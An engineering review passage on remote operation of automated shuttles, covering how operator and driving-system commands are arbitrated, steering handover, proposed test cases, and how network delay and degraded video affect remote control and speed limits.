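Arbitration is the rule that selects one command when several compete for the steering and brakes. Le Large and colleagues use an arbitration graph, in which each behaviour, such as following the lane, has an invocation condition that determines when it may start and a commitment condition that determines whether it may continue. An arbitrator picks one of the available behaviours by fixed priority or by comparing their costs. Teleoperation has the highest priority in their graph. It becomes available after 25 seconds at a standstill and stays active until the operator explicitly releases it.

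The explicit release prevents the ADS from resuming before the operator has agreed, but if the operator forgets to hand back control, their changes stay in force. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* lists two alternatives: the vehicle offers to resume and the operator accepts, or the vehicle resumes automatically. It calls for research into which is faster and more reliable. Until that research is done, a sensible compromise is to require the release and limit how long the operator's changes remain valid.

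An operator can have high priority without controlling the wheels directly. In Le Large and colleagues' system, the operator changes the limits within which the planner works, and the planner still calculates the path. A safety module like Kerbl and colleagues' can sit between the planner and the steering. In such a design, the operator's input takes priority over the ADS's ordinary plan but not over the safety module.

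Passengers and other employees may also send commands. The EU regulation requires a way for passengers to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a frightened passenger could press the stop button while the shuttle is passing the van on the operator's instructions. Wolf and colleagues distinguish the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle, from a fleet manager, who watches all of them. They consider letting the fleet manager stop vehicles too, but doubt whether someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about each vehicle. A workable rule would let anyone with authorisation stop the shuttle, but only the operator who holds the session redirect it.

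### When the ADS may refuse

Suppose the operator approves a path that crosses a cyclist's. The ADS has newer information than the operator, whose video is always slightly delayed, and it can measure the distance to the cyclist. If it follows the approved path, the operator's mistake leads to a collision. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) supports refusal in such a case. It distinguishes an instruction from a pure command. The system must keep people safe when it carries out an instruction, and it remains responsible for the manoeuvre. Lu and colleagues describe the German model similarly, saying that the ADS decides when and how to execute a remote command.

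The argument for letting the operator override the ADS is that the ADS often requests help because it has got something wrong. In the simulation with the manhole, an ADS that could always refuse commands would have rejected every path through the smoke and left the vehicle stopped. A fault can also make the ADS refuse safe commands along with dangerous ones, for example if a dirty sensor falsely detects a wall across the road.

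Both arguments are sound but concern different errors, and a narrower permission can satisfy both. The operator should be able to overrule one judgement, such as "this smoke is an obstacle", without switching off collision avoidance for everything else. The French ministry's document allows this, since it accepts that an operator's action can prevail over the system's while the system continues to drive. To test it, testers could hide a dummy pedestrian behind artificial smoke, have the operator mark the smoke as safe to drive through, and move the dummy into the path as the shuttle sets off. The shuttle should drive through the smoke and stop for the dummy. The test is needed because Le Large and colleagues list the effect of changing surroundings on the operator's input as an open research question.

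The ADS should treat a stop command differently from a steering command and never refuse to stop. A wrong steering command can cause a collision within a second, and one that arrives late may turn the shuttle the wrong way for its new position. Stopping by mistake usually causes only a delay, and a late stop command still slows the shuttle. The ADS also has less basis for rejecting a stop, because the operator may have noticed something that no sensor covers, such as a passenger caught in a door.

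The automated driving system (ADS) may still need some freedom over where to stop. Suppose the shuttle is passing a van at 15 km/h and needs another 10 metres to get back into its lane. Finishing the pass takes 2.4 seconds, while stopping at once leaves the shuttle facing oncoming traffic until someone moves it. But if the operator pressed the button because a child has fallen in front of the bumper, 10 metres is too far. The station therefore needs separate controls for a normal stop, for which the ADS selects a safe place within a fixed distance, and an emergency stop that brakes immediately. Wolf and colleagues come close to the same conclusion. Their diagram assumes that a minimal risk manoeuvre is always safe, and they note that without this assumption the system would need an emergency stop that overrides the ADS. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) likewise requires that the operator be able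 to trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop the vehicle from following its path.

### How the ADS can misread the operator

An ADS cannot observe what an operator intends, so a rule determines whether an input, such as force on a wheel, a pedal position or a click, is an override. With a steering wheel, control usually passes to the human when the torque exceeds a set value.

If the steering torque needed to take control is low, an operator can take over by accident. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, used a threshold of 0.2 newton metres in one control mode. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a force of about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. An operator who rests a forearm on the wheel while reaching for a telephone could exceed it. Raising the threshold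 tenfold would filter out most such touches, but also the small, careful corrections an operator might make when steering into a bend. Requiring the force to last for 0.3 seconds helps filter out brief knocks, but a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres in that time.

The rule for returning control to the automation can also fail. In the same study, the automation began to regain authority once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for a second. A driver who holds the wheel still on a straight road applies hardly any torque, so the automation begins to take over just as it would if the driver had let go. A remote operator could believe they were still driving while the ADS was steering again.

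Mouse and keyboard stations can produce similar errors. A double click can approve one path and then the next one that appears under the cursor. A click on "slower" may mean that the operator wants to take over speed control, or only that they want a gentler ride through one bend. A separate "take control" button removes much of the ambiguity, because the ADS no longer has to infer a change of controller from the force of an input. The button adds a step in an emergency, so an emergency stop should work without it.

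### Steering wheels at different angles

In remote driving, no mechanical link connects the steering wheel at the operator's station to the vehicle's road wheels. If the operator takes over while the shuttle is following a bend, the road wheels are at an angle, but the steering wheel may be pointing straight ahead. In that case, the steering motor turns the road wheels to match the steering wheel, and everyone on board feels a jolt.

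At 30 km/h in a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a vehicle's sideways acceleration is v²/R, or 1.4 m/s². If the steering straightens within 0.1 seconds, that acceleration disappears at a rate of about 14 m/s³. This rate of change, called jerk, makes standing passengers lose their balance. The EU's passenger limit of 5 m/s³ is a reasonable benchmark even though it does not govern remote driving, because passengers fall just as easily whoever is steering.

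One remedy is to align the station's steering wheel with the road wheels before control passes. A motor turns the steering wheel to match, and the system blocks the transfer until the difference between the two angles is small. James (2019) patented a mechanism of this kind, *Steering wheel recoupling mechanism for autonomous vehicle*, for a steering wheel inside the car. Another patent, *Systems and Methods for Vehicle Steering Control*, describes a feedback force on the driver's wheel when the two angles differ by more than a threshold, and a transition phase of shared control. Both patents describe designs and are not evidence that the transfer is smooth in practice. A cheap station with no motor in its wheel can instead display the target angle and wait until the operator has matched it.

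The other remedy is to blend the two commands. During a blending time T, the steering angle is

δ = (1 − s) δ_ADS + s δ_operator,

where s rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the bend above, any blending time longer than about 0.3 seconds keeps the jerk below 5 m/s³. But blending does not correct a wrong angle. If the operator leaves the station's wheel pointing straight ahead, an abrupt transfer carries the shuttle to the edge of its lane in 0.8 seconds. With two seconds of blending it gets there in 1.6. The passengers feel no jolt, and the operator has gained only 0.8 seconds in which to notice the mistake. Alignment should therefore come first, with blending to smooth out the small difference that remains.

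The commanded speed also has to match the vehicle's actual speed at takeover. In Kerbl and colleagues' direct control mode, the operator commands a steering angle and a desired speed. If the station's desired speed started at zero, a takeover at 30 km/h would begin with unexpected braking. The return to the ADS can also cause a jolt unless the ADS plans its first path from the actual speed and steering angle.

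A human also needs time to get used to the vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that drivers need between 1 and 20 seconds to take over from automation after a warning, and may swerve and overshoot for a few seconds afterwards. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels 167 metres in 20 seconds, which is another reason to transfer control at a standstill where possible.

### Sharing the wheel or trading it

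George and colleagues compared two ways of combining a driver's steering with the automation's. In haptic shared control, both continuously apply force to the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the automation is about to do and push against it. In traded control, either the driver or the automation has full authority, and control switches between them at the torque threshold described above.

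The researchers put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback wheel. Each drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of country road once manually and then eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. In every automated run, the system failed without warning to account for a motorcyclist and steered onto a course that would end in a collision unless the driver intervened. The participants knew that such failures could happen.

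Four of the eight expected differences between the modes appeared. The figures below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean higher values under traded control.

| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | +1.33 | Yes |
| Largest steering torque by the driver | +0.57 | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.35 | Yes |
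| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | Yes |
| Conflict between the two torques | −0.10 | No |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.00 | No |
| Jerk | −0.10 | No |
| Deviation from the automation's path | −0.10 | No |

Drivers reacted sooner and kept further from a collision under shared control than under traded control. But part of the large difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. They stopped timing when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's under shared control, but when the driver gained authority under traded control. The takeover counts are even harder to compare, because two quick corrections can count as two takeovers under shared control but as one under traded control, where the automation waits for a second before it resumes control. The difference in time to collision is smaller, but it does not depend on these definitions.

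The jerk result does not show that the changes of control were smooth. The researchers averaged jerk over whole runs of about 103 seconds, and a jolt of 14 m/s³ lasting 0.1 seconds adds only about 0.4 m/s³ to that average. Four participants complained that readjusting after abrupt takeovers took effort. George and colleagues recommend that future studies examine specific moments instead of whole-run averages.

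Feeling in control was also a poor guide to how well drivers responded to the failure. Those who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The experiment confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between driving data and questionnaire answers: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

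All these drivers sat in the simulated car, with no network between them and the wheel. A remote operator would feel the automation's force late, and a late force could push against a correction the operator has already made. The study therefore gives a reason to try shared control at a remote station but does not show that it would work there.

### The test cases and what to measure

Each way the override can fail becomes a test case. The first row of the table is the baseline for the others, and testers should run it for every command the station can send.

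| Command | How to produce it | Correct result | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Approve a clear path, or take over the steering in a bend | The vehicle responds once and confirms | Transfer time, lateral deviation, peak acceleration and jerk |
| Refused | Approve a path that a dummy cyclist is about to cross | The shuttle waits, and the station shows the reason | Time until the refusal appears, any movement, smallest gap |
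| Conflicting | Press the passenger's stop button while the shuttle passes the van | The higher-ranking command wins and stays in force | Number of switches, time with two controllers or none, peak jerk |
| Stale | Hold an approval back for three seconds | The shuttle discards it and tells the operator | Age on arrival, any movement |
| Duplicated | Deliver the same command again after 0.1 and 10 seconds | The shuttle acts once | Number of responses, total distance |
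| Accidental | Rest a forearm on the wheel, or brush a pedal | The ADS keeps driving | Share of touches that transfer control, lateral deviation |
| Cautious but intended | Steer or brake very gently | Control passes to the operator | Share of inputs missed, time until recognition |
| Sent during a minimal risk manoeuvre | Send a new route, an approval and a second stop while the shuttle brakes | The shuttle keeps braking | Change in deceleration, stopping distance, final position |

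Transfer time should be measured both to when the vehicle begins to follow the new controller and to when its path settles within the permitted lateral deviation. If the vehicle begins to follow the new controller after 0.3 seconds but weaves for another four, the transfer takes 4.3 seconds to finish. Testers should measure lateral deviation from the intended path, and record peak acceleration and jerk in a window of a few seconds around the transfer.

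The vehicle's own records are too coarse to measure how quickly it responds to the operator. The EU regulation requires the ADS to log the remote operator's requests and inputs, but only to the nearest second and with an accuracy of plus or minus one second. The log must also preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so investigators can establish which command came first but not whether the shuttle took 0.2 or 0.8 seconds to respond. Testers need their own instruments and a common clock for the station and the vehicle.

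Jerk is particularly hard to measure accurately because calculating it from acceleration magnifies noise. If a sensor takes 100 readings per second with a random error of 0.05 m/s², the error alone produces a false jerk of about 7 m/s³ between successive readings, which is above the EU limit even when the vehicle is parked. The data therefore need smoothing, and the test report has to state how much, since heavy smoothing can hide a real jolt.

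During a minimal risk manoeuvre, testers should try each command just as braking begins, halfway through the manoeuvre, and immediately before the shuttle stops. Under the EU rules the operator may confirm a path only at a standstill, so the shuttle should refuse an approval that arrives even a tenth of a second before it stops. It must not store the approval and set off once it has stopped, because the operator may have seen a cyclist in the meantime and no longer want it to move.

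## How delay and poor video affect control of the vehicle

When an operator drives a vehicle remotely, they see where it was a moment ago, and their command takes effect a moment later. During a delay t, a vehicle at speed v travels

d = v × t.

A vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds (ms), while one moving at 6 km/h travels only 1.4 metres during a delay of 850 ms. Delay can also cause the operator's own corrections to make the vehicle weave more and more widely. Poor video makes control harder still by hiding details or making them harder to recognise in time.

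### Where the delay comes from

Seven stages separate an event on the road from the vehicle's response. The examples in the table come from three papers. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. *Design and Evaluation of Remote Driving Architecture on 4G and 5G* (den Ouden, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports track tests in the Netherlands. *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads* (Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer model.

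| Stage | What takes time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Waiting for the next picture and recording it | Up to 33 ms of waiting at 30 pictures per second |
| Encoding | Compressing the picture for the network | Varies with the encoder and its settings |
| Network | Carrying the video to the operator | 10 to 24 ms on average (Ji and colleagues) |
| Display | Buffering, decoding and drawing the picture | Up to 17 ms of waiting on a 60 Hz screen |
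| Human response | Noticing, deciding and moving | 500 to 1,000 ms (den Ouden and colleagues) |
| Command | Carrying the steering or braking command back | About 23 ms (Testouri and colleagues) |
| Actuator | Turning the wheels or applying the brakes | 100 ms (Ji and colleagues) |

The mobile network often causes only a small part of the video delay. Researchers in Luxembourg placed a running clock in front of a test car's camera and compared it with the clock visible on the operator's screen. The picture was 202 ms old on average, ranging from about 150 to over 300 ms. A data packet took only 28 ms to cross the network and return. If the trip to the operator took half of that, the camera, encoder, decoder and screen caused nearly 190 of the 202 ms, and a faster radio link would have helped little.

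Steering delay can be longer than video delay. The Luxembourg car usually responded to steering commands with little delay, but the delay sometimes reached 750 ms, including network delay. Testouri and colleagues considered the system safe below 20 km/h. This was an engineering judgement, since they did not compare how accurately people drove at different speeds.

The Dutch tests show how much the operator and the station can add to the steering delay. A driver in the car began to turn before passing each cone of a slalom, while remote drivers almost always turned after passing it. At 10 km/h over 4G, one remote driver turned 4.3 to 5.7 metres later than the driver in the car, a lag of 1.5 to 2 seconds. Den Ouden and colleagues suggest that the limited view and the lack of sound and feel may have contributed to the lag, along with the processing delay.

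Methods of measuring delay differ in precision and in how much of the path from camera to screen they cover. Filming two clocks covers the whole path, but the Luxembourg team put the accuracy of its readings at only about 50 ms. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) describes a more precise method, which writes the sending time into a small patch of pixels in each picture and reads it at the other end. This leaves out the delay added by the camera's exposure and the screen. A flashing light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen can measure the whole path precisely.

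Halving a round-trip time can also give the wrong one-way delay. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes experiments in which the delay was about 100 ms towards the vehicle and 300 ms in the other direction. Testers can avoid this error by measuring each direction separately, using the common clock they need anyway.

### Why delay destabilises steering

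Suppose the shuttle is pointing slightly to the left of its lane, and the operator steers right. With a delay, the operator keeps steering right after the shuttle has straightened, because the screen still shows it pointing left. The shuttle swings too far to the right, the operator corrects late again, and the next swing may be larger.

The crossover model, which engineers developed in the 1960s to describe pilots, expresses this mathematically. It treats the person and the vehicle as one loop in which the error e changes at a rate that depends on the error one delay earlier:

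e′(t) = −ω e(t − τ).

Here τ is the total delay around the loop, including the person's own. The crossover frequency ω, in radians per second, describes how vigorously the operator corrects. Even without delay, the vehicle's response lags a quarter of a cycle, or π/2, behind the correction, because it takes time for a change in steering to change the vehicle's course. The delay adds a lag of ωτ. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π, each correction reinforces the swing that it should reduce. The phase margin is the lag still available before that happens:

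phase margin = π − π/2 − ωτ = π/2 − ωτ.

The phase margin must be positive, so the crossover frequency ω must stay below π/(2τ), where τ is the total delay. An operator who is already following a lane may respond within about 0.25 seconds, faster than someone who has to interpret a new event. If nothing else adds delay, the limit is about 6.3 rad/s. Another 0.3 seconds of video and command delay raises the total to 0.55 seconds and lowers the limit to about 2.9 rad/s.

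Speed enters through the steering. In the simple vehicle model used earlier, the heading changes at the rate vδ/L, where δ is the steering angle and L the wheelbase. If the operator turns the road wheels by k degrees for every degree of heading error, then ω = kv/L. The condition for stability becomes

k × vτ/L < π/2.

For a shuttle with a wheelbase of 3 metres and an operator with k = 1, ω is 2.8 rad/s at 30 km/h. A total delay of 0.25 seconds leaves a phase margin of about 50 degrees, and the shuttle settles quickly. At 0.55 seconds the margin is only 2 or 3 degrees, so the shuttle weaves for a long time after every disturbance. Either halving the speed or steering half as sharply raises the margin to about 46 degrees.

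Ji and colleagues found the same combination of delay, speed and wheelbase in a fuller model, in which an automatic controller corrects the car's position as well as its heading. With a 0.5-second delay, their simulated car settled onto both a straight path and a circle of 5-metre radius at 10 km/h. At 20 km/h, it weaved before settling onto the straight path and never settled onto the circle. A test on a straight road can therefore miss instability that appears in a bend.

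Control can also fail abruptly as delay increases. Khalil and Kwon ran 180 simulations in which a remote computer steered a car at a target speed of 30 km/h using only delayed video. The car completed every route with 150 ms of video delay, but fewer than half with 225 ms. Adding delay to the commands made it fail sooner. These figures apply to one controller that could not predict the car's movement, so they are not limits for human operators. However, they show why testing only at 100 and 300 ms could miss the delay at which control breaks down.

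The crossover model can be too pessimistic because people look ahead, learn how the vehicle responds, steer more gently and slow down. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* lists prediction and adaptation among the human abilities that its own simple operator model lacks. The crossover model can also be too optimistic because it assumes a constant delay, a clear picture and an operator who never looks away.

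It also leaves out the forces that a driver in the car can feel, though this may matter little at low speeds. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) report *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) describes an experiment with Delft University of Technology in which simulating the vehicle's motion at the operator's seat had no measurable benefit in slow scenarios.

### What experiments with people found

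Four sets of experiments cover total delays from 74 to 1,250 ms. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) summarises four experiments by the Swedish road research institute VTI, three in simulators and one with a real vehicle. In South Korea, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for the delay at which driving on a simulated road deteriorates, in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*. A Swiss project tested two automated vehicles at very low speed, and its leaders explained the results to Sauvain for *When no one is behind the wheel*. In Munich, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) combined delay with degraded video in *Driving Through the Network*.

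| Experiment | People and task | Speed | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, simulators | 114 people; town and country roads with sudden hazards | Low in town, high in the country | 74 to 289 ms in total | Little change in driving |
| VTI, real vehicle | 18 people; line following, slalom, reversing and parking | Chosen by the driver | 155, 295 and 495 ms in total | Most noticed a change at 495 ms |
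| Lim and colleagues | 20 people; simulated double lane change between cones | Chosen by the driver | 0 to 900 ms added to commands | Path error clearly higher at 500 and 900 ms |
| Swiss project | Slalom and parking with two real vehicles | Up to 6 km/h | Up to 1,250 ms | Practicable up to 850 ms, more concentration needed from 1,000 ms |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25 people; simulated route with roadworks, pedestrians and other obstacles | About 23 km/h on average in one condition | About 413 to 700 ms in total | More steering corrections, no clear change in crashes |

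The Swedish participants were poor at recognising delay. Of the 88 people in the simulators who did not know the researchers were changing it, only three said they had noticed a difference in delay. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering, and some who drove the real vehicle suspected the wind. A station therefore cannot rely on its operator to report growing delay. The 26 people who knew the exact delay drove about as well as those who did not.

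Delays of up to 289 ms changed driving only slightly, but they may still be harmful. Participants drove the same course several times and learned where the hazards were, which can mask an effect of delay. In two of the three simulator experiments, they also rated their control of the vehicle lower at 289 ms. In preliminary results with the real vehicle at 495 ms, mental demand and effort were higher, and participants rated their own performance lower.

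Lim and colleagues conclude that people can drive consistently with delays of up to 300 ms. Drivers' average path error was 0.27 with no delay, 0.26 at 300 ms, 0.32 at 400 ms, 0.43 at 500 ms and 0.99 at 900 ms. Only the errors at 500 and 900 ms differed statistically significantly from the error with no delay. The experiment did not locate exactly where error begins to rise, so 300 ms is a cautious estimate.

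Their participants also changed how they drove. They slowed down as the delay grew to 300 ms, but at 900 ms they completed the section in about half the time they took at 300 ms. The researchers think they gave up on following the course and just headed for the end. Some vehicles went so far off the course that they hit few cones. Testers who count only cone strikes could score such a run as good, so leaving the course must itself count as a failure.

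Low speed helps explain the Swiss result. Even with a delay of 1,250 ms, a vehicle at 6 km/h travels only 2.1 metres before the delay ends. The project leaders told Sauvain that operators could still essentially manoeuvre the vehicles. They limited this conclusion to freeing a stuck vehicle at up to 6 km/h, and said that nobody had yet tested a concept for remote driving at higher speeds with such delays.

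### What poor video adds

A mobile connection can carry only a limited amount of data per second, so the encoder has to discard detail, and a lower bitrate leaves less of it. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested a best case of 9,000 kilobits per second (kbit/s) with no added delay. They then combined 100 or 300 ms of added delay with 2,000 or 500 kbit/s. The simulator already had a delay of 413 ms, so the total delays were roughly 500 and 700 ms.

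With 300 ms of added delay and 2,000 kbit/s, the average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. The researchers could not establish that it stayed within this range at 500 kbit/s with the same delay. Participants also made more steering reversals at the longer delay, which suggests they were correcting more often. No condition had a short total delay, so the experiment did not measure how much harm the first 413 ms did.

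Average speed is also a weak measure of safety. With 100 ms of added delay and a bitrate of 500 kbit/s, participants crashed about 0.28 times per drive. With 300 ms, the estimated crash rate was 2.3 times higher, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of about 30% to a rise of more than sevenfold. Average speed hardly changed, but neither crash rate would be acceptable on a public road.

The researchers recommend monitoring operators' heartbeats to detect overload early, but their results contain a contradiction. The table shows both heart rate and the interval between beats rising with delay, whereas a faster heartbeat means shorter intervals, which is how the text describes them. Until someone resolves this contradiction, heart rate is a poor basis for passing or failing a system.

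Operators may notice poor video before it measurably affects them. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants felt that moderate compression worsened both the picture and their performance, although their reaction times did not clearly change. Stronger compression lengthened reaction times. Test plans should therefore include tasks that depend on fine detail, such as recognising a hand signal or a thin chain across a driveway, as well as lane keeping.

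### Why no single delay can serve as the pass limit

Published limits on delay vary. According to Jernberg and Andersson, earlier reviews describe delays above 170 ms as harmful, up to 250 ms as tolerable, 300 ms as manageable for a skilled operator and 500 ms as acceptable for simple, slow tasks. The reviews consider continuous driving impossible above 700 ms, but the Swiss vehicles drove a slalom at walking pace with a delay of 850 ms, so that limit does not hold at such low speeds.

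The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In Luxembourg, "glass-to-glass" latency meant the delay from the camera to the operator's screen. In Munich, the researchers used the term for the time between a steering input and its effect appearing on the screen, which includes the command and the vehicle's response, so comparing 202 ms with 413 ms would be meaningless. Some experiments also report only the delay they added. The 300 ms added in Munich brought the total to about 700 ms, while VTI's 289 ms was already the total.

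The effect of delay also depends on the task. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a simulator study in which a 300 ms delay clearly worsened driving on a course with pylons but was often tolerable in simpler or slower scenarios. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people controlling a small mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 ms. A robot, a shuttle and a truck differ in wheelbase, steering response and room for error, so a delay limit found for one is only a starting point for setting the limit for another.

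Expressing the delay as the distance travelled during it removes some of the confusion, but does not give a universal limit either. The Munich participants covered more than 4 metres in 700 ms at 23 km/h. That might be harmless on an empty straight road, but it would not be in a bend where the shuttle has only 45 centimetres on either side.

A usable delay limit specifies the vehicle, the speed and the part of the delay it covers. *Transmission line latency*, a requirement from the European research project VALU3S, does this for a 1,890-kilogram tow truck with a top speed of 5 km/h. It allows 200 ms for video and 50 ms for driving commands. Over the combined 250 ms, the truck travels 35 centimetres at top speed. The test adds delays up to those values and checks that an operator can still drive normally. For the shuttle, testers would also have to measure whether it stays within its lateral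 limits, because assessors could interpret "normally" differently.

### Variable delay and frozen pictures

Operators adapt more easily to a constant delay than to one that keeps changing. Den Ouden and colleagues measured network delays that were usually short but occasionally reached almost 500 ms. These peaks don't show up in an average, so testers should also report a high percentile, such as the delay that 95% of packets stay below, along with the highest peak and how long it lasted.

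Lost data make the delay rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern. If a new picture fails to arrive, the delay grows steadily until another arrives, then suddenly drops. Ji and colleagues simulated this with a controller that parked a car. When the network lost few packets, the average delay predicted the car's path well. They then tried two random patterns of packet loss, each with 90% of the packets missing and an average delay of 0.46 seconds. The two paths were similar at a top speed of 11 km/h but very different at 22 km/h.

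Better video can overload the network. In the same model, video at 32 megabits per second lost 0.2% of its packets with one vehicle per kilometre of lane and about 90% with two. A successful trial with a single shuttle is therefore weak evidence that a fleet would work on the same street. Testers can reproduce a busy network with an emulator that adds controlled delays and packet losses.

Losing even a few packets can matter because each picture is split across many of them. If a picture needs 20 packets and each has a 1% chance of getting lost, about 18% of pictures will be incomplete. The damage can carry over into later pictures because encoders often send only the changes from the previous one. When den Ouden and colleagues combined 1% loss with an average delay of only 20 ms in a simulator, their operators did not complete a single slalom run. The same settings hardly affected where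 they stopped in a straight-line braking test, so braking alone is a poor test of video quality.

The researchers discarded runs in which the video visibly dropped frames, so their track results apply only to good connections. Even then, one of the three remote drivers could not complete the slalom at 40 km/h on either 4G or 5G.

A frozen picture is especially dangerous because it can look like a quiet street, while the speed display may still update and the vehicle may still obey commands. At 30 km/h, a one-second freeze hides 8.3 metres of travel. The station should check when the camera recorded each picture, because software that repeats the last picture can still report 30 pictures per second. Khalil and Kwon included such a check in their system, which brakes if the problem persists.

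Testers can freeze the front camera while leaving the commands and other displays working, then freeze only a side camera. They should run both tests while the shuttle is moving and again while it is waiting to set off, when a still picture looks most natural. In each test, they should record how long the station takes to mark the picture as old, how far the shuttle travels in that time and any commands the operator sends before the warning. A complete loss of the connection needs separate tests because the operator can no longer send commands.

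### Predictive displays

A predictive display estimates where the vehicle will be when a new command takes effect. It may draw an outline of the vehicle on the delayed video or shift the picture to match the predicted viewpoint. During a delay τ, a vehicle travelling at speed v through a bend of radius R moves forward by vτ and turns by vτ/R. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 300 ms and a radius of 50 metres, the outline should be drawn 2.5 metres further along the road and turned about 3 degrees further into the bend. If the prediction is right, the operator can steer by the outline as though most of the technical delay had disappeared.

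The prediction needs the correct delay. If the display assumes 300 ms when the actual delay is 500 ms, the outline is 1.7 metres too far back at 30 km/h. The prediction also needs a good model of the vehicle, and the model may be wrong on a slippery road or when the brakes respond late.

Other road users are harder to predict than the vehicle. A cyclist crossing at 18 km/h moves 1.5 metres in 300 ms. A display that only shifts the picture still shows the cyclist in the old place on the road, and the operator, feeling more in control, may drive faster towards them. Lim and colleagues acknowledge progress in predicting camera pictures but consider existing compensation methods too unreliable to ensure complete safety.

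A test should compare the position predicted by the display with the vehicle's measured position, particularly during hard braking and just after a sudden change in delay. Testers should also run the same course with the prediction switched off. Smoother steering with the prediction on is an improvement only if operators notice a dummy pedestrian stepping out as quickly as they do with it off.

### Speed limits tied to delay

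Slowing down is a more dependable remedy, because it does not require a prediction of what anyone else will do. Ji and colleagues recommend it when the delay is high, and Germany's ordinance on remote driving turns it into a rule. The text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), caps the speed of remote driving at 80 km/h. It allows 0.2 seconds for the video and command delays together. If they exceed that, the system must warn the operator and calculate a lower speed:

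new speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay.

When the delay rises from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, the rule lowers a speed of 30 km/h to 24 km/h and a speed of 80 km/h to 64 km/h. This keeps the product of speed and delay constant, so the vehicle covers the same distance during the delay as before, and the sideways error in a given bend stays the same. The rule also helps with stability, because the operator's own response time does not grow with the network delay. The total delay therefore grows by a smaller proportion than the network delay, and the lower speed more than makes up for it.

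How strict the rule is depends on the starting speed. With a delay of 0.85 seconds, one calculation gives a limit of 7 km/h, close to the Swiss limit, for a vehicle that was driving at 30 km/h, but 19 km/h for one driving at 80 km/h. If the delay persists, the ordinance requires another calculation from the reduced speed. Read literally, the ordinance would lower the limit from 30 to 24, then 19, then 15 km/h at a steady delay of 0.25 seconds, even though the connection has not become worse.

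The 0.2-second limit also excludes the operator's response and the time the wheels need to turn. The command delay ends when the command reaches the actuators, so a car with the slow steering response seen in Luxembourg could meet the limit and still be hard to drive. If the command delay is taken as half the round-trip time, the video and command delays in Luxembourg add up to about 225 ms, slightly over the limit. However, the measurements were accurate only to about 50 ms, so the true total could be above or below the limit.

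The operator has to slow the vehicle manually. Braking gently at 1 m/s² from 30 to 24 km/h takes 1.7 seconds and 12.5 metres, so the rule cannot protect against a sudden peak in delay. A test should raise the delay in one step and measure when the warning appears and when the vehicle reaches the new speed. Another useful test moves the delay back and forth between 0.18 and 0.25 seconds. The ordinance does not specify how long the delay must exceed the limit before the warning starts, and an operator who receives a warning every few seconds may start ignoring it.

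To help operators judge the risk themselves, the display must show the lane, the vehicle's path, the current delay and the stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the delay. The station may show the delay as an estimated position or path on the video, which permits a predictive display.

### Commands to an ADS that keeps steering

If the ADS keeps steering, it corrects the vehicle's path using its own sensors, so the delay between the vehicle and the operator is not part of the steering loop. The delay therefore does not reduce the phase margin. The Swiss project leaders told Sauvain that latency has virtually no effect on safety in remote assistance. That is fair for steering stability, but the operator's decision can still be out of date by the time the vehicle acts on it.

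Suppose an operator looks at a picture that is 300 ms old, takes four seconds to approve a path around the van and sends a command that takes another 100 ms to arrive. If the operator does not look at the cyclist again, their information is 4.4 seconds old when the shuttle receives the approval. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. Cutting the technical delay from 400 to 100 ms would reduce this distance by only 1.5 metres, because most of the delay is the operator's thinking time. When the operator tells a moving shuttle to stop, however, the technical delay adds directly to the stopping distance.

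Poor video can also lead to a wrong decision while the shuttle is stopped. If the picture freezes between flashes of the van's hazard lights, the operator may conclude that the van is waiting in traffic. Testers can show operators the same scene with clear, compressed and frozen video and compare their decisions. In the earlier test, where a dummy cyclist crosses the approved path, they can also record how old the operator's information was when the shuttle received the command.

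## Losing the connection during an override

When the connection fails completely, the operator can neither see the road nor stop the vehicle, so safety depends on the equipment on board. If the automated driving system (ADS) can stop the vehicle safely by itself, losing the connection is only an inconvenience. But an operator often steps in because the ADS has reached the limit of its operational design domain (ODD), and the ADS was not designed to stop safely beyond that limit.

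### A fallback that may not work where the vehicle needs it

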